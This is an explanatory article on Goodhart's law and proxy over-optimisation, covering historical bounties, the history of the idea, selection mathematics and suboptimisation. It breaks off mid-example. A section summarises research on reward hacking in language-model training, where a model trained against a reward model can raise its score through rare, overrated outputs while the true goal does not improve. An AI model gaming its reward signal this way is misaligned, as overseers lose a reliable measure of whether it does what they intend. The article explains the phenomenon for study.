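# Over-optimisation of proxy metrics in economics, health, education and machine learning

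## What it means to over-optimise a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal, the harder-to-measure outcome that whoever sets the measure wants. Education officials, for instance, want children to learn and reward schools for test scores. Raising the proxy often improves the goal, at least at first, so scores and learning both go up. Past some point, the proxy may keep rising while the goal stalls or declines. Over-optimising a proxy means continuing to raise it after the goal has started to get worse.

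The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Writers on management, medicine, schooling and machine learning have described versions of it. Suboptimisation is a separate problem, in which one part of a system does well by its own criterion whether or not the whole system benefits.

### The Hanoi rat bounty of 1902

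In the 1890s the French colonial government of Hanoi built modern sewers under the city's European quarter. Brown rats that had arrived on ships and trains moved in, and some climbed up the pipes and out of the toilets. Bubonic plague was spreading in southern China, and researchers had recently linked it to rats and their fleas, so in the spring of 1902 the government began a campaign to kill the rats.

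The historian Michael Vann came across the campaign by chance in 1995, in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. In an interview that Franceschini published as *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, he recalled opening a file titled "Destruction of Animals in the City" and finding about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed each day from April to July 1902. The daily totals began in the hundreds and soon reached many thousands. On the radio programme Freakonomics, Vann read out counts of 7,442 rats for 19 May and 20,114 for 12 June, the highest. The numbers then fell until the last form reported none, and the file contained no explanation for the decline.

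Vann pieced the rest together from other archives. The city first hired Vietnamese workers to go down into the sewers, and some of them went on strike. It also offered residents a bounty of one cent per rat. Vann told Marc Jason Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) that officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails. After about three months, they noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They found villagers farming rats for the bounty, and a trade that brought rats in from all over northern Vietnam.

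The goal in Hanoi was fewer rats, as a means of keeping out the plague, and the proxy was the number of tails. Optimisation pressure is how hard a person, institution or algorithm pushes to raise the proxy. In Hanoi it came from the cent per tail and the number of people who wanted the money. Gaming is deliberately raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, such as cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go. The switch from bodies to tails made this much easier, because a rat can go on breeding without its tail. People could have gamed either rule, though, by passing off dead rats from the countryside as Hanoi rats.

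Divergence, a weakening of the link between proxy and goal once somebody pursues the proxy, can happen without gaming. The hired catchers killed real rats in the sewers, but Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* reports that, based on population modelling, they could not keep up with the rats' breeding, as one pair produces 35 to 70 young a year. A daily kill of 20,000 may have been a better indication of how many rats there were to catch than of how many were left.

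Most retellings overlook the limits of the records, which count dead rats and tails. Vann's interviews mention no count of living rats, so the size of the population before, during and after the campaign is unknown. He told Saigoneer that the French were furious at paying for a scheme that was increasing the number of rats, which is evidence of what officials came to believe. Accounts also differ on the order of events. Freakonomics attributes the large daily kills to hired exterminators and places the bounty afterwards, while Franceschini dates a bounty on dead rats to April. Another Saigoneer article, *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, describes the records as disorganised and incomplete, and dates the peak to 21 June instead, with 20,112 rats.

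In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) retell the story and add that the rat population surged when the programme ended, because people released their now worthless rats. Vann describes no such release in these interviews. The story of the Delhi cobras does end that way, but it is itself questionable.

### The curve, and three claims about it

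As people optimise a proxy harder, the proxy and the goal typically rise together at first. The goal then levels off while the proxy keeps rising, and eventually the goal falls. Not every case follows this pattern, and in many, nobody optimises hard enough to reach the point where the goal stops rising.

These invented figures for a city like Hanoi illustrate the stages. Each row shows what the city would look like at the end of summer for a given bounty size.

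| Bounty | Tails delivered | Rats left in the city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 |
| Small | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Moderate | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Large | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Very large | 80,000 | 92,000 |
| Extreme | 120,000 | 105,000 |

With a small bounty, each tail handed in means one fewer rat in the city. With a moderate bounty, some catchers bring in rats from the countryside, so 30,000 tails mean only 20,000 fewer rats in the city. A large bounty brings in 50,000 tails, but the reduction is still 20,000. If the bounty is higher still, people farm rats they would otherwise have killed, some of the farmed rats escape, and the number in the city rises again.

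People who invoke Goodhart's law tend to run together three claims that come apart in this table.

- The proxy becomes less informative. This is already true of the moderate bounty, where an official who equates tails with dead city rats overestimates the progress by half. But the city is still gaining. John and colleagues use the term "proxy failure" in this weak sense, for a divergence and not necessarily a complete breakdown.
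- The goal stops improving. This happens between the moderate and the large bounty. The extra money is wasted, though the rats are no more numerous than before.
- The goal ends up worse than if nobody had optimised at all. Only the extreme bounty does this.

The very large bounty over-optimises the proxy, since the city would have fewer rats if it paid less, yet the city is still better off than with no bounty. A critic who shows that a target has gone past its best point has therefore made a case for easing it. To justify abolishing it on these grounds, the critic must show that having no target would be better still, which is much harder.

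It is harder partly because real administrators rarely see the right-hand column. They need a held-out measure, which is a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for raising. Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, had one almost by luck. In 2007 it offered hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig killed on its land, while a researcher, Robert Holtfreter, was tracking the pigs with GPS collars and traps. In a Freakonomics interview, he estimated that there were around 1,000 pigs when the bounty began. A year and a half later, hunters had reported more than 1,000 kills, but his data showed the population growing, and he spoke of seeing it double.

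There were signs of gaming. Hunters reported implausible numbers of kills at places Holtfreter knew well, and a local meat processor described calls from people hoping to collect tails, although the post's staff said they had no record of fraud. The post was also handing out cafeteria waste as bait, which fed the pigs the hunters missed. The region was recovering from a drought, so there was more food in the woods anyway.

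The pig bounty provides better evidence than Hanoi's because someone measured the goal separately from the proxy. It shows that the tail count was a poor guide to the number of pigs. It is less certain that the bounty left the post with more pigs than it would otherwise have had, because the drought would have ended anyway and the programme did not compare the post with a similar one that paid no bounty. In Hanoi, the farming and smuggling support only the claim that the proxy became less informative, and the other two claims are plausible guesses.

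### From Ridgway to Strathern

V. F. Ridgway described the idea before it had its name, in "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", published in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1956. Martin's summary of the article includes the case of interviewers at a public employment agency whose superiors judged them by the number of interviews they held. They hurried through the interviews and spent little time finding people jobs. Ridgway did not think that more measures would necessarily solve this, and he described problems with multiple and composite measures too. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* recounts his observation that employees may treat figures collected purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job, which means a measure can affect how people work even when no reward is attached to it.

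Ridgway called quantitative measures useful tools, but warned that careless use could produce side effects that outweigh the benefits. "The cure is sometimes worse than the disease", he wrote, in a passage that Ness Labs reprints in *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"*. This is the strongest of the three claims, and he made it only about some cases.

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is now known as Campbell's law. It is usually cited to *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), though versions go back to 1969. The law covers damage to both the proxy and the goal. A school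 that changes its pupils' answers after a test has corrupted the score, and one that drops everything except test practice may have corrupted the schooling as well.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made a narrower claim in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Officials there hoped to steer the economy using statistical relationships they had seen in past data. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The claim is about relationships between quantities, and "tend to" allows for exceptions. He did not mention cheating in that sentence or claim that the economy ends up worse off.

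In the same year, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research. This problem differs from Goodhart's because the reward was for the wrong thing from the start, so no statistical relationship has to collapse.

The wording most people now quote came two decades later. In a 1996 book chapter on accountability, Keith Hoskin gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in a 1997 article about audit in British universities as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

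Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, not just a statistical regularity, and stronger because it states as fact what he described as a tendency. Read literally, it is too strong. In the invented figures above, a moderate bounty makes the tail count a worse measure, but an official could still learn something from it. Both sentences are claims about information, and neither implies that the goal suffers, although people regularly quote them as if they did.

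### The Delhi cobras

The most popular illustration of over-optimising a proxy is probably not true. In the usual version, the British authorities in Delhi offer a reward for dead cobras, and residents start breeding them. When the authorities find out and cancel the reward, the breeders release their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in a 2001 book. The finance professor who tells it on Freakonomics gives no date or source, and attributes the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever". Vann, on the same programme, proposes calling it the rat effect instead.

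British India paid for dead snakes. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) draws on official correspondence about a trial in Bangalore in 1873, where Dr Edward Nicholson paid 8 annas for each cobra. Villagers brought him bags of as many as twenty. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, they brought far fewer. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would make no visible difference to the number of cobras, while a high one would lead people to fetch them from distant places and keep them "alive until required for the market". This was a prediction, and he does not report having seen anyone do it.

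The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, made the fullest search for the story's origins in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. It traced rumours of breeding to Madras in 1873, Bengal in 1876 and Bombay in 1877, but found none in Delhi. A London newspaper reported the Madras allegation but immediately cast doubt on it, since the countryside held more snakes than anyone could catch. In Bombay, officials used the risk of breeding to argue against raising the reward, but cited no actual breeders. The Bombay government later asked the local natural history society about the risk, and its secretary replied in 1887 that breeding for the reward was "highly improbable". In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office and a supporter of bounties, rejected the idea because venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay.

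The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The Society is not neutral, since it wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", but it gives dates and file numbers that others can check. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, also found little evidence for the Delhi story. A search can miss records, and according to the 1887 letter, people who found snakes' eggs did keep them until they hatched, to claim the reward on any venomous young, though this falls short of farming cobras. The Delhi story has no known contemporary source.

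### Kinds of evidence

A case report like Vann's can establish that something happened and how people did it, but not how often such things happen, and writers pick cases because they are striking. Administrative records cover many schools or hospitals over many years, with real stakes, and a researcher who has a held-out measure can check whether the goal moved with the proxy. But it is hard to work out from records what would have happened without the target. In an experiment, the researcher decides, preferably at random, who faces the incentive or receives the drug, and compares them with those who do not. This is the most direct way to test whether optimising the proxy left the goal worse off than not optimising it, though many experiments are short and their settings artificial. In experiments on machine-learning systems, researchers can also raise the optimisation pressure step by step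 and plot how the goal changes, which is rarely possible with people. Theory can prove that a proxy must fail, or cannot fail, under stated assumptions, but other evidence is needed to show how often those assumptions hold.

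## Mathematical results on when pursuing an imperfect measure harms the goal

A proxy can diverge from its goal for several unrelated reasons, and the mathematics depends on which one applies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that Garrabrant had listed in an earlier discussion.

- Regressional: picking the highest score also picks the largest errors in the score. The applicant with the best test result was probably lucky as well as able.
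- Extremal: the link between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its highest readings understate the likely damage.
- Causal: acting on the proxy changes whatever tied it to the goal. A developer who builds many windmills where the wind was strongest slows the wind there.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims responds to the proxy, as the rat farmers around Hanoi did.

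Regressional and extremal failures can happen even when someone only chooses among existing options. A causal failure requires an action that changes the system, and an adversarial failure requires another party. Several of these failures often occur together.

Manheim and Garrabrant, like Goodhart, describe how a statistical relationship collapses and do not assume that the goal suffers. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, the scores on two tests will probably correlate less than before, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off than they would have been without the drill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the same mechanisms and also warns that they do not make every proxy harmful.

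### Picking the highest score

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to put into numbers. Let G be the goal, D the discrepancy and M the proxy, so that

M = G + D.

Suppose an employer tests applicants for a job and hires whoever scores highest. G is how well an applicant would do the work, and D is everything else that affects the score, such as luck on the day. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

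Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of 10 scores averages 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18. Ability and luck contribute equally to the score, so each makes up half of the best score on average, and the expected ability of the person hired is 1.09. The same calculation works for larger pools.

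| Applicants | Expected top score (M) | Expected ability of the person hired (G) | Expected ability if the employer could see G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Testing more applicants always gets the employer a better worker on average, though each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. The winning score also exceeds the winner's ability by a growing margin, from 1.09 with 10 applicants to 2.29 with 1,000.

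In this model, the test also becomes less informative among the highest scorers, even though the goal keeps improving. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all applicants but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers.

A noisier test makes the gain smaller but doesn't reverse it. If D had a variance of 3, ability would supply a quarter of the winning score instead of half. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that the real gain equals the proxy's gain multiplied by the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. For a large number of candidates N, the proxy's gain grows roughly as √(2 ln N). Some errors do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same constant for every option, which leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged.

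### When very large errors are less rare

The reassuring result depends on the bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as x grows. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike people's heights, which have light ones.

Suppose the employer's test now measures ability perfectly, except that for one applicant in a thousand the marking software fails and prints a random number between 0 and a million. With 10 applicants, a failure is unlikely, and the expected ability of the person hired is 1.52, well above the 1.09 of the noisy test. With 100 applicants it is 2.27. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, in which case the employer in effect hires someone at random, and the expected ability drops to 1.19. With 10,000 it is practically 0, the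 average of the whole pool. (These errors have an upper limit, so they are not strictly heavy-tailed, but over this range they have the same effect.)

Comparing an applicant with ability 1 to one with ability 0 shows why the tail matters so much. To clear a cut-off of 10, the first applicant needs luck of at least 9 and the second needs at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the first applicant is to clear each cut-off under three distributions of luck.

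| Cut-off | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If luck follows a bell curve, raising the cut-off increasingly favours able applicants. If luck is exponentially distributed, each extra unit of luck needed reduces an applicant's chance of success by the same factor, so raising the cut-off doesn't change the mix of successful applicants. If luck follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, the chance falls by a fixed factor only each time the luck needed doubles. An applicant who needs 9 units of luck is then hardly more likely to succeed than one who needs 10, and a very high cut-off selects almost at random.

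El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled optimisation as keeping only the top fraction of candidates by the measure and letting that fraction shrink. They assumed that the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. They proved that when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed, the goal rises and then levels off. This is their weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless.

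In the strong form, further optimisation does harm. This occurs when the goal is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 but the discrepancy follows a power law with finite variance. The goal rises at first, then falls back towards one half, its average without selection. If the goal also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, it dominates the top scores and the proxy becomes an excellent guide. If both follow power laws but the discrepancy has a much heavier tail, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

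"Harm" here means doing worse than the optimiser would have done by stopping earlier. If applicants are scored on ability plus luck, and luck is independent of ability, an abler applicant is at least as likely as a less able one to clear any cut-off. The selected group therefore cannot be less able on average than the whole pool. Independent errors, however heavy-tailed, can erase all the gains from selection, but they cannot make the result worse than no selection.

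A high correlation between the measure and the goal gives little protection against this waste. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is only a rough guide. In their plot where the goal and the discrepancy between measure and goal both follow power laws, it would have predicted harm from about the top one in 256, but the harm began at about one in four million. They also simulated another heavy-tailed discrepancy, a log-normal one, and saw the goal rise, fall and then rise to a new high, though they caution that the computations may be unreliable.

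Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied similar reasoning to the training of language models. Developers often train a model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. They usually subtract a penalty for differing from the original model's behaviour, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is intended to keep the model producing answers that the reward model scores accurately.

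Kwa and colleagues proved that penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour cannot guarantee that training improves the goal if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed. For example, a trained model might behave as before except that, once in a million answers, it produces one that the reward model overrates by ten million points. Its average score rises by ten, but the penalty is close to zero because its behaviour has barely changed, and the goal is no higher than before training. "Catastrophic" in their title refers to this lack of improvement. The proof does not require the errors to be independent of the goal, but it shows only that such a model exists, and they note that what training finds depends on how it proceeds.

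They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets the goal grow without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the forum post behind the paper, advises that when errors are independent, "you shouldn't optimize too hard" if they are heavy-tailed, but can optimise as hard as you like if they are light-tailed.

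To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models. They used the models to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used one of them to score another 16,000 written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though one set was ambiguous. A search for text with extremely high scores found only small gains. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, training against such models should not harm the goal. Earlier experiments nevertheless found that it could, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent.

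### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Assuming independence makes the proofs easier but is often unrealistic. For example, the applicants who would be worst at a job may have the most reason to buy leaked test answers, in which case a very high score is partly evidence against the applicant.

The favourable result can fail when errors depend on ability, even if they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of ability. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which ability follows a bell curve and the test is exact except for people within one standard deviation of the average, whose scores also reflect good or bad luck. A sufficiently high score then almost always belongs to a lucky applicant of middling ability, so as the cut-off rises, the expected ability of those who pass stays bounded instead of growing without limit.

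Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and worked through two cases. In one, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with any correlation between them, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. Selecting for high M then raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between the two fades among the top scorers. They call this "benign". For a very high cut-off m, the expected goal is approximately

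m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, D)) / (Var(G) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(G, D)),

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. With independent standard normals the fraction is one half, as in the employer's table. The numerator is also the covariance between goal and proxy, so with jointly normal quantities a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns against it, however hard anyone selects.

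In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting for M now drives the goal towards 0, its minimum, which is worse than not optimising at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for this outcome, a more severe meaning than the word had in the 2024 paper. Lighter tails make the goal fall faster. With a power-law exponent of 3, doubling a high cut-off cuts the expected goal to about a quarter, and with an exponent of 5, to about a sixteenth. The weight of the tail therefore does not determine the outcome by itself when the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other.

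El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the goal falls without limit. The discrepancy between the proxy and the goal averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so a routine check of the proxy's accuracy would reveal no problem. But the discrepancy has a heavier tail where the goal is worse, so selecting for extreme proxy values favours those cases.

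El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a more realistic case, a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimated this drift. Across all versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The researchers do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal across all candidates and still select one that scores far below the best.

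### Leaving something out

Schools and companies often have to divide a limited amount of time or money rather than choose from a pool of candidates. A proxy that leaves out one use of these resources draws them away from that use.

Suppose a school divides 100 hours between arithmetic (*a* hours) and reading (*b* hours). The value to pupils is √a + √b, so each extra hour of a subject helps less than the one before. The school's proxy counts only arithmetic, which initially gets 20 hours.

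| Arithmetic hours (proxy) | Reading hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At the start, moving an hour from reading to arithmetic gains about 0.11 and loses about 0.06. The gain and loss are equal when each subject has 50 hours. After that the school is over-optimising, although its pupils are still better off than at the start until arithmetic reaches 80 hours. The last hour moved gains 0.05 and loses 1. By then the pupils are worse off than if the school had never pursued the proxy, even though the proxy measured arithmetic perfectly and nobody cheated. A school that started with 60 hours of arithmetic would harm its pupils from the first hour it moved.

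*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about proxies that omit part of what people value. It assumes that value rises with every feature of the world that people care about, and that these features compete for limited resources. The proxy is fixed, rises with each feature it includes, and omits at least one. The optimiser raises the proxy as far as possible. If this process converges, every omitted feature ends at its minimum, because the optimiser could otherwise trade what remained of it for more of something the proxy counts.

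An omitted feature at its minimum need not be a disaster. In the school example, pupils still get a value of 10. The loss becomes unlimited under two further conditions. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. Fully optimising the proxy then brings value down to or below any level you name. Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition under some technical assumptions, including that the contributions of the different features add up.

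Their example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each feature is 5, the total is 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement can end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, total value rises briefly, levels off and then falls, and optimising the proxy eventually does harm whichever two features it includes.

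Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found changes to the model that remove the harm. If the optimiser has to leave the omitted features unchanged, a suitably chosen proxy measures the true gain. A school with ten idle hours could then give them all to arithmetic without changing the time spent on reading. People can also keep revising the proxy so that it counts whatever currently matters most, as the school would by switching its target to reading once arithmetic reached 50 hours. This works if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

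A proxy can do this kind of damage even if it includes the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that also gives a small reward for a means of reaching that goal. In its main example, the optimiser must spend a long time in an ordinary state after each visit to the final goal, but it can collect the small reward continuously. An optimiser that maximises its average reward therefore keeps collecting the small reward and never goes on to the final goal.

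### Where the models apply

The selection model suits choosing from a large pool without changing it, such as hiring from a list of applicants or screening thousands of chemical compounds. Overfitting in machine learning, where a model does better on the data used to build it than on new data, is partly the same effect. The omitted-features model suits a fixed budget or timetable, and resembles economists' model of a worker who divides effort between measured and unmeasured tasks. Neither model covers the rat farming in Hanoi, where people bred rats to collect a bounty.

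Neither model makes harm inevitable. In the selection model, the goal falls only if selection is strong enough and the discrepancy between proxy and goal either has a heavy enough tail or depends on the goal in an unfortunate way. The omitted-features result requires the measured and omitted features to compete for resources. If arithmetic lessons also taught enough reading, more of them would not reduce the total. The result also assumes that the optimiser never stops and that nobody changes the proxy, but a head teacher can stop adding lessons or change the measure.

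*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a proxy can be catastrophic however slightly it differs from the goal. But the proof uses an artificial proxy that departs from the goal only in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. According to the paper, the most natural proxies will probably serve people well when the match is close.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because real discrepancies are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This is a serious problem, since an employer who tested the faulty marking software on 100 applicants would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure. The claim about the default is weaker,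 because it depends on how often real discrepancies are heavy-tailed or largest where the goal is worst, which the theorems do not address.

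## Optimising a part and optimising the whole

The school that spent every hour on arithmetic harmed its pupils by optimising only one part of their education. This is called suboptimisation, and organisations risk it whenever they divide work among departments and judge each by its own measure of success.

Two economists at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that advised the US military, analysed the problem. Both wrote about operations research, which uses scientific methods to help people choose between courses of action. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that researchers usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind, and warned that using the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, explained why dividing up decisions makes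 wrong criteria more likely.

### Why organisations divide decisions

To optimise fully, a firm would have to compare every possible use of its resources at once, since even bookkeepers and overhead cranes compete for the same money, and allow for every outside event that might change the answer. Nobody can do this, so a government splits its budget among departments, which split theirs among programmes and projects, and a company leaves many choices to divisions and foremen. Even one person may set a budget for clothes and then choose a suit without reconsidering the budget for food. McKean used "sub-optimization" for choices from a fairly narrow list by "an administrative level other than the highest", and thought people had to accept it.

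His running example was a firm choosing how to deliver machine parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that rail would cost the delivery department $100,000 a year and a fleet of trucks $110,000. Trucks would also let the firm choose better sites for new plants, saving the production department $25,000, and give the advertising department space on their sides worth $5,000. The delivery department chooses rail and saves $10,000. The firm as a whole is $20,000 worse off than it would have been with trucks, although nobody has cheated and the delivery department's accounts are correct.

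McKean compared such side effects to the smoke from a factory's coal, which raises the neighbours' laundry bills but not the factory's costs. He also warned that a department may treat equipment the firm already owns as free. If the delivery department uses an idle truck, for example, the firm loses whatever another department could have done with it.

Departments may also judge their own work by a poor measure. One of McKean's examples is a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense. Suppose spending $1,000 brings in $50,000 of sales, while spending $10,000 brings in $200,000. The smaller budget has the higher ratio, 50 compared with 20. But if the firm keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before selling expenses, the smaller budget earns it $14,000 and the larger one $50,000. McKean expected the problem to be worse in government, where an office might count licences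 granted per dollar or letters written per typist, and usually has no profit figure to check these measures against.

### Scope and measure

The delivery department measured its own costs correctly but ignored the rest of the firm. The sales department used a ratio that did not properly measure even its own contribution. An organisation can have either fault without the other.

Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, discussed a suggestion to judge the escort screens that protect merchant ships by their probability of stopping submarines from getting through. He observed that the navy could probably do best by this test by keeping all its ships in harbour. If planners ruled that out, the answer would be very dense screens, but there would then be few of them, perhaps too few to move enough shipping across the Atlantic. He advised distrust of any criterion that needs one added constraint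 after another to stop it from giving absurd results.

The table extends his example. Only the harbour case is his.

| | Faithful measure | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **A part:** protecting ships from submarines | Escorts minimise the number of submarines that reach the ships. They keep every ship in harbour, and no supplies arrive. | Escorts maximise the number of depth charges they drop. They bomb empty sea, and the ships are no safer. |
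| **The whole:** supplying the war | Commanders maximise the value of what arrives to the forces that need it. They accept some losses to get cargo through. | Commanders maximise the tonnage landed. Ships fill up with heavy goods that nobody needs. |

The escorts who keep ships in harbour already count submarines correctly, so a better count would not help. They need responsibility for the cargo as well. The commanders who maximise tonnage are already responsible for the whole operation, but they need a better measure. Either fault can occur in medicine. A drug may correct one marker but harm the patient in another way, or the marker may be a poor guide to the disease.

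The distinction between scope and measure depends on the point of view. To the commanders, the number of submarines that get through is a proxy for supplying the war, and it leaves out cargo. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted features would then apply. McKean likewise treated suboptimisation as one reason criteria go wrong. The distinction is still useful because problems of scope and measure need different remedies, and because a system can fail when everyone in it is pursuing exactly what they want.

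McKean proposed that a department use the criterion that top executives would use if they had time to examine its problem. According to Hitch, this only requires the analyst to recognise the general features of the whole organisation's problem, not to solve it. He was less confident in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), where he argued that analysts often cannot contribute at a low level unless they also contribute at a high one.

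### A production line and its slack

Suppose a production line has three stages, which can process 100, 60 and 90 units an hour. The second stage limits output to 60 units an hour. If the first stage runs at full speed, 40 unfinished units pile up every hour. The table shows what happens when the firm changes one stage at a time.

| Change | Capacities | Finished units per hour | Hourly pile-up before the second stage |
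|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 60, 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Faster first stage | 150, 60, 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Faster second stage | 100, 90, 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Slower first stage | 60, 60, 90 | 60 | 0 |

Speeding up the first stage raises that stage's productivity by half but adds nothing to the line's output. After an eight-hour shift, 720 unfinished units are waiting instead of 320, and the firm has paid for their materials and must store them. The same effort at the second stage would have raised output by half. Beyond 90 units an hour, however, more capacity there would also be wasted, because the third stage would become the limit.

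Slowing the first stage does not reduce the firm's output. But a manager who rates each stage by how busy its machines are would see a machine that makes 60 units when it could make 100 as 40% idle, and would try to use the spare capacity.

Spare capacity, or slack, matters even more when the workload varies. Suppose a repair workshop handles one job at a time, and jobs arrive at random and take an hour on average, with the exponential distribution that queueing models usually assume. If the workshop is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before a repair starts is *u*/(1 − *u*) hours. This is 4 hours if the workshop is busy 80% of the time, 9 hours at 90% and 19 hours at 95%. A manager who halves the idle time from 10% to 5% makes the workshop look more efficient but more than doubles the wait. Whoever needs the repaired machine bears the delay, which won't appear in the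 workshop's accounts unless someone charges for it. Similarly, steps that make each bank safer can make the banking system more fragile.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes a number of minutes equal to the number of drivers on it divided by 100, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. One route has the narrow road first and the other has it second. The drivers divide evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

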